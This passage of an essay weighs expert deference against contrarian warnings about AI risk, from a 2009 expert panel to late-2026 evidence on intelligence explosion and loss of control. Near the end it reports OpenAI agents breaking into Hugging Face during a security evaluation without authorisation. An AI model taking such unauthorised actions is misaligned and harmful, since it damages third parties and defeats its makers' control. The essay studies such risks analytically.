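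Base rates make this worse for the outsider. Suppose that one in every hundred warnings that experts ignore is sound, and that a clever donor accepts 80% of the sound ones and only 10% of the rest. Out of 100 warnings, the donor will on average accept 0.8 sound ones and 9.9 unsound ones. Fewer than one in thirteen of the accepted warnings will be sound, though all of them will have seemed convincing. This is easy to miss because few people write about the mavericks who were wrong.

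Lewis's test for people who believe experts have overlooked an argument is to publish it and see whether experts change their minds. Bostrom did this for AI risk with his book. In the surveys that followed, experts' support for safety research rose, while their estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe stayed about the same. By Lewis's test, the advocates were right that the subject deserved more work, but the experts' response gives less support to the view that disaster is likely.

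Lewis admits that his rule has gaps. Some questions have no experts, and he calls his own subject at the time, catastrophic biological risks, so little studied that it barely had agreed methods. It can also be hard to know which experts to ask. In the early 1940s, the obvious experts on bombs were specialists in explosives, who would generally have denied, wrongly, that bombs many orders of magnitude more powerful were coming. The physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. AI researchers in 2009 may have been in the position of the explosives specialists, but the advocates of work on AI risk lacked the kind of tested theory that the physicists had.

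### Questions nobody is paid to answer

Yudkowsky wrote a short book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, against this kind of modesty. In its opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he takes up the 2009 question. Almost no academics worked on how to keep very capable AI systems safe before 2015, and he asks whether he should have concluded that there was no useful work to do, since otherwise academics would have been doing it.

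Yudkowsky answers with an economist's joke. Two economists see a $20 note on the pavement, and one says it can't be real because somebody would have picked it up. The inference depends on how many people could have taken the money and how much they wanted it. It is silly on a quiet street but sound on the floor of Grand Central Station, where thousands of people have walked past for hours. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky defers completely to the market on share prices, because firms pay physicists large sums to find errors, anyone who finds one can profit by correcting it, and the results come in quickly.

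Yudkowsky's contrasting case is the Bank of Japan, which he thought was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew, and nobody outside the bank could profit by correcting its policy, so an expensive mistake could persist even though several economists had pointed it out. The bank changed its policy in 2013, and by his account the economy had been shrinking and then grew by 2.3%. He admits that he picked the example because it suits his argument. One country's growth after one policy change is also weak evidence, and he was siding with some economists against others, not disagreeing with the whole profession.

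In 2009, solving part of the AI risk problem or finding a fatal flaw in the argument for it would have done little for a researcher's career. In that respect, the field resembled the Bank of Japan more than the stock market. The rush of applications for Elon Musk's funding in 2015 suggests that incentives had been keeping at least some people away.

This kind of explanation is too easy to produce, since almost every field has poor incentives somewhere. Yudkowsky warns in a later chapter, *Living in an inadequate world*, that a sloppy thinker can dismiss even physicists' findings about the Higgs boson as the product of a broken academic system. "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it," he writes. He also admits that he was badly wrong to back an unorthodox theory of obesity, and that he lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on some measures than he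 expected. Even a correct account of bad incentives shows only that the field's silence is weak evidence. It brings the donor back to the 20% in the illustrative calculation but gives no reason to go higher.

Lewis and Yudkowsky disagree less about the 2009 case than their general positions suggest. Lewis makes an exception for questions without real experts, and AI risk was close to being one. They differ over whether outsiders can recognise such exceptions, and Lewis is more convincing when an outsider's only evidence is a story about incentives. But outsiders can check some exceptions by asking researchers whether they have read the argument and what is wrong with it.

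Deference is a much better reason for not believing the advocates than for not investigating their claims. Lewis compares successful contrarians to venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance but still wrong most of the time. That is enough for venture capitalists to make money. A donor, unlike someone who is only forming a belief, could accept the panel's judgement that catastrophe was unlikely and still pay for a few months of investigation, because one sound warning in thirteen would justify the expense when the warning concerns human survival.

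### Reasonable and right

The panel could have judged sensibly in 2009 even if its conclusion was wrong, just as someone who declines to bet on a six has judged well even if the die then shows a six.

Given the evidence at the time, the panel was reasonable to doubt that an intelligence explosion was near. Its members had much weaker grounds for reassuring the public about the danger without limiting that reassurance to the near future, because their expertise was in building systems.

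The absence of a catastrophe by late 2026 is very weak evidence that the AI researchers who dismissed long-term risk were correct. Suppose one person in 2009 put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1% and another put it at 20%, with the risk spread evenly over the 91 years. The first would have given a 99.8% chance of reaching 2026 safely, and the second about 96%, so seventeen safe years only slightly favour the first estimate. They favour it even less if most of the risk comes late, when machines are more capable.

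### The three doubts in late 2026

Horvitz and Selman had listed scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. Google DeepMind has given conflicting evidence about an intelligence explosion. Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, however, the company's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI that helps to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases".

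Both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI assistance may be contributing a great deal just to keep progress at the same pace. In Good's intelligence explosion, each improvement also has to bring the next one sooner. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and the panel's doubt may yet prove correct. But its main reason, that no existing project could lead to self-improving systems, no longer holds. A leading laboratory's own statements now differ only on how much its systems are already helping.

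The doubt about a "coming singularity" is harder to check, because the word has no agreed meaning. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, about 2030, has not yet arrived. In 2009, the chairs reported that their colleagues called the field's progress disappointing. Few AI researchers would say that now, and forecasts of human-level AI have moved earlier. A person who doubts Kurzweil's vision today therefore needs a reason other than disappointing progress, which was the reason available at Asilomar.

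There is now a new kind of evidence about loss of control. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported, in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", that OpenAI agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. AI systems had therefore taken harmful action that their makers had not authorised, without anyone having to make them malicious. This counts against anyone who thought in 2009 that such behaviour would happen only in films.

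The incident is much weaker evidence of *large-scale* loss of control, because OpenAI kept changing its models and releasing new ones in the following months. The agents were also taking part in a hacking test, so the incident is a poor guide to what similar systems would do if asked to do bookkeeping. It makes one step in the advocates' argument more credible, that capable systems can pursue a goal in ways their makers did not intend. The panel's third doubt was about whether more capable systems could also defeat every attempt to correct them, and that question remains open.

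Incidents like this do give researchers feedback they lacked in 2009 about how capable systems get around their limits. A field that studies enough of them could earn an outsider's trust on danger as well as engineering. Kahneman and Klein warn, though, that some feedback misleads. They give the example of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, did not wash between patients, and so spread the disease. Engineers who correct every fault they can see in a weak system may become just as confident. But the faults that matter most may be ones that a weak system never shows, as Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine was meant to illustrate.
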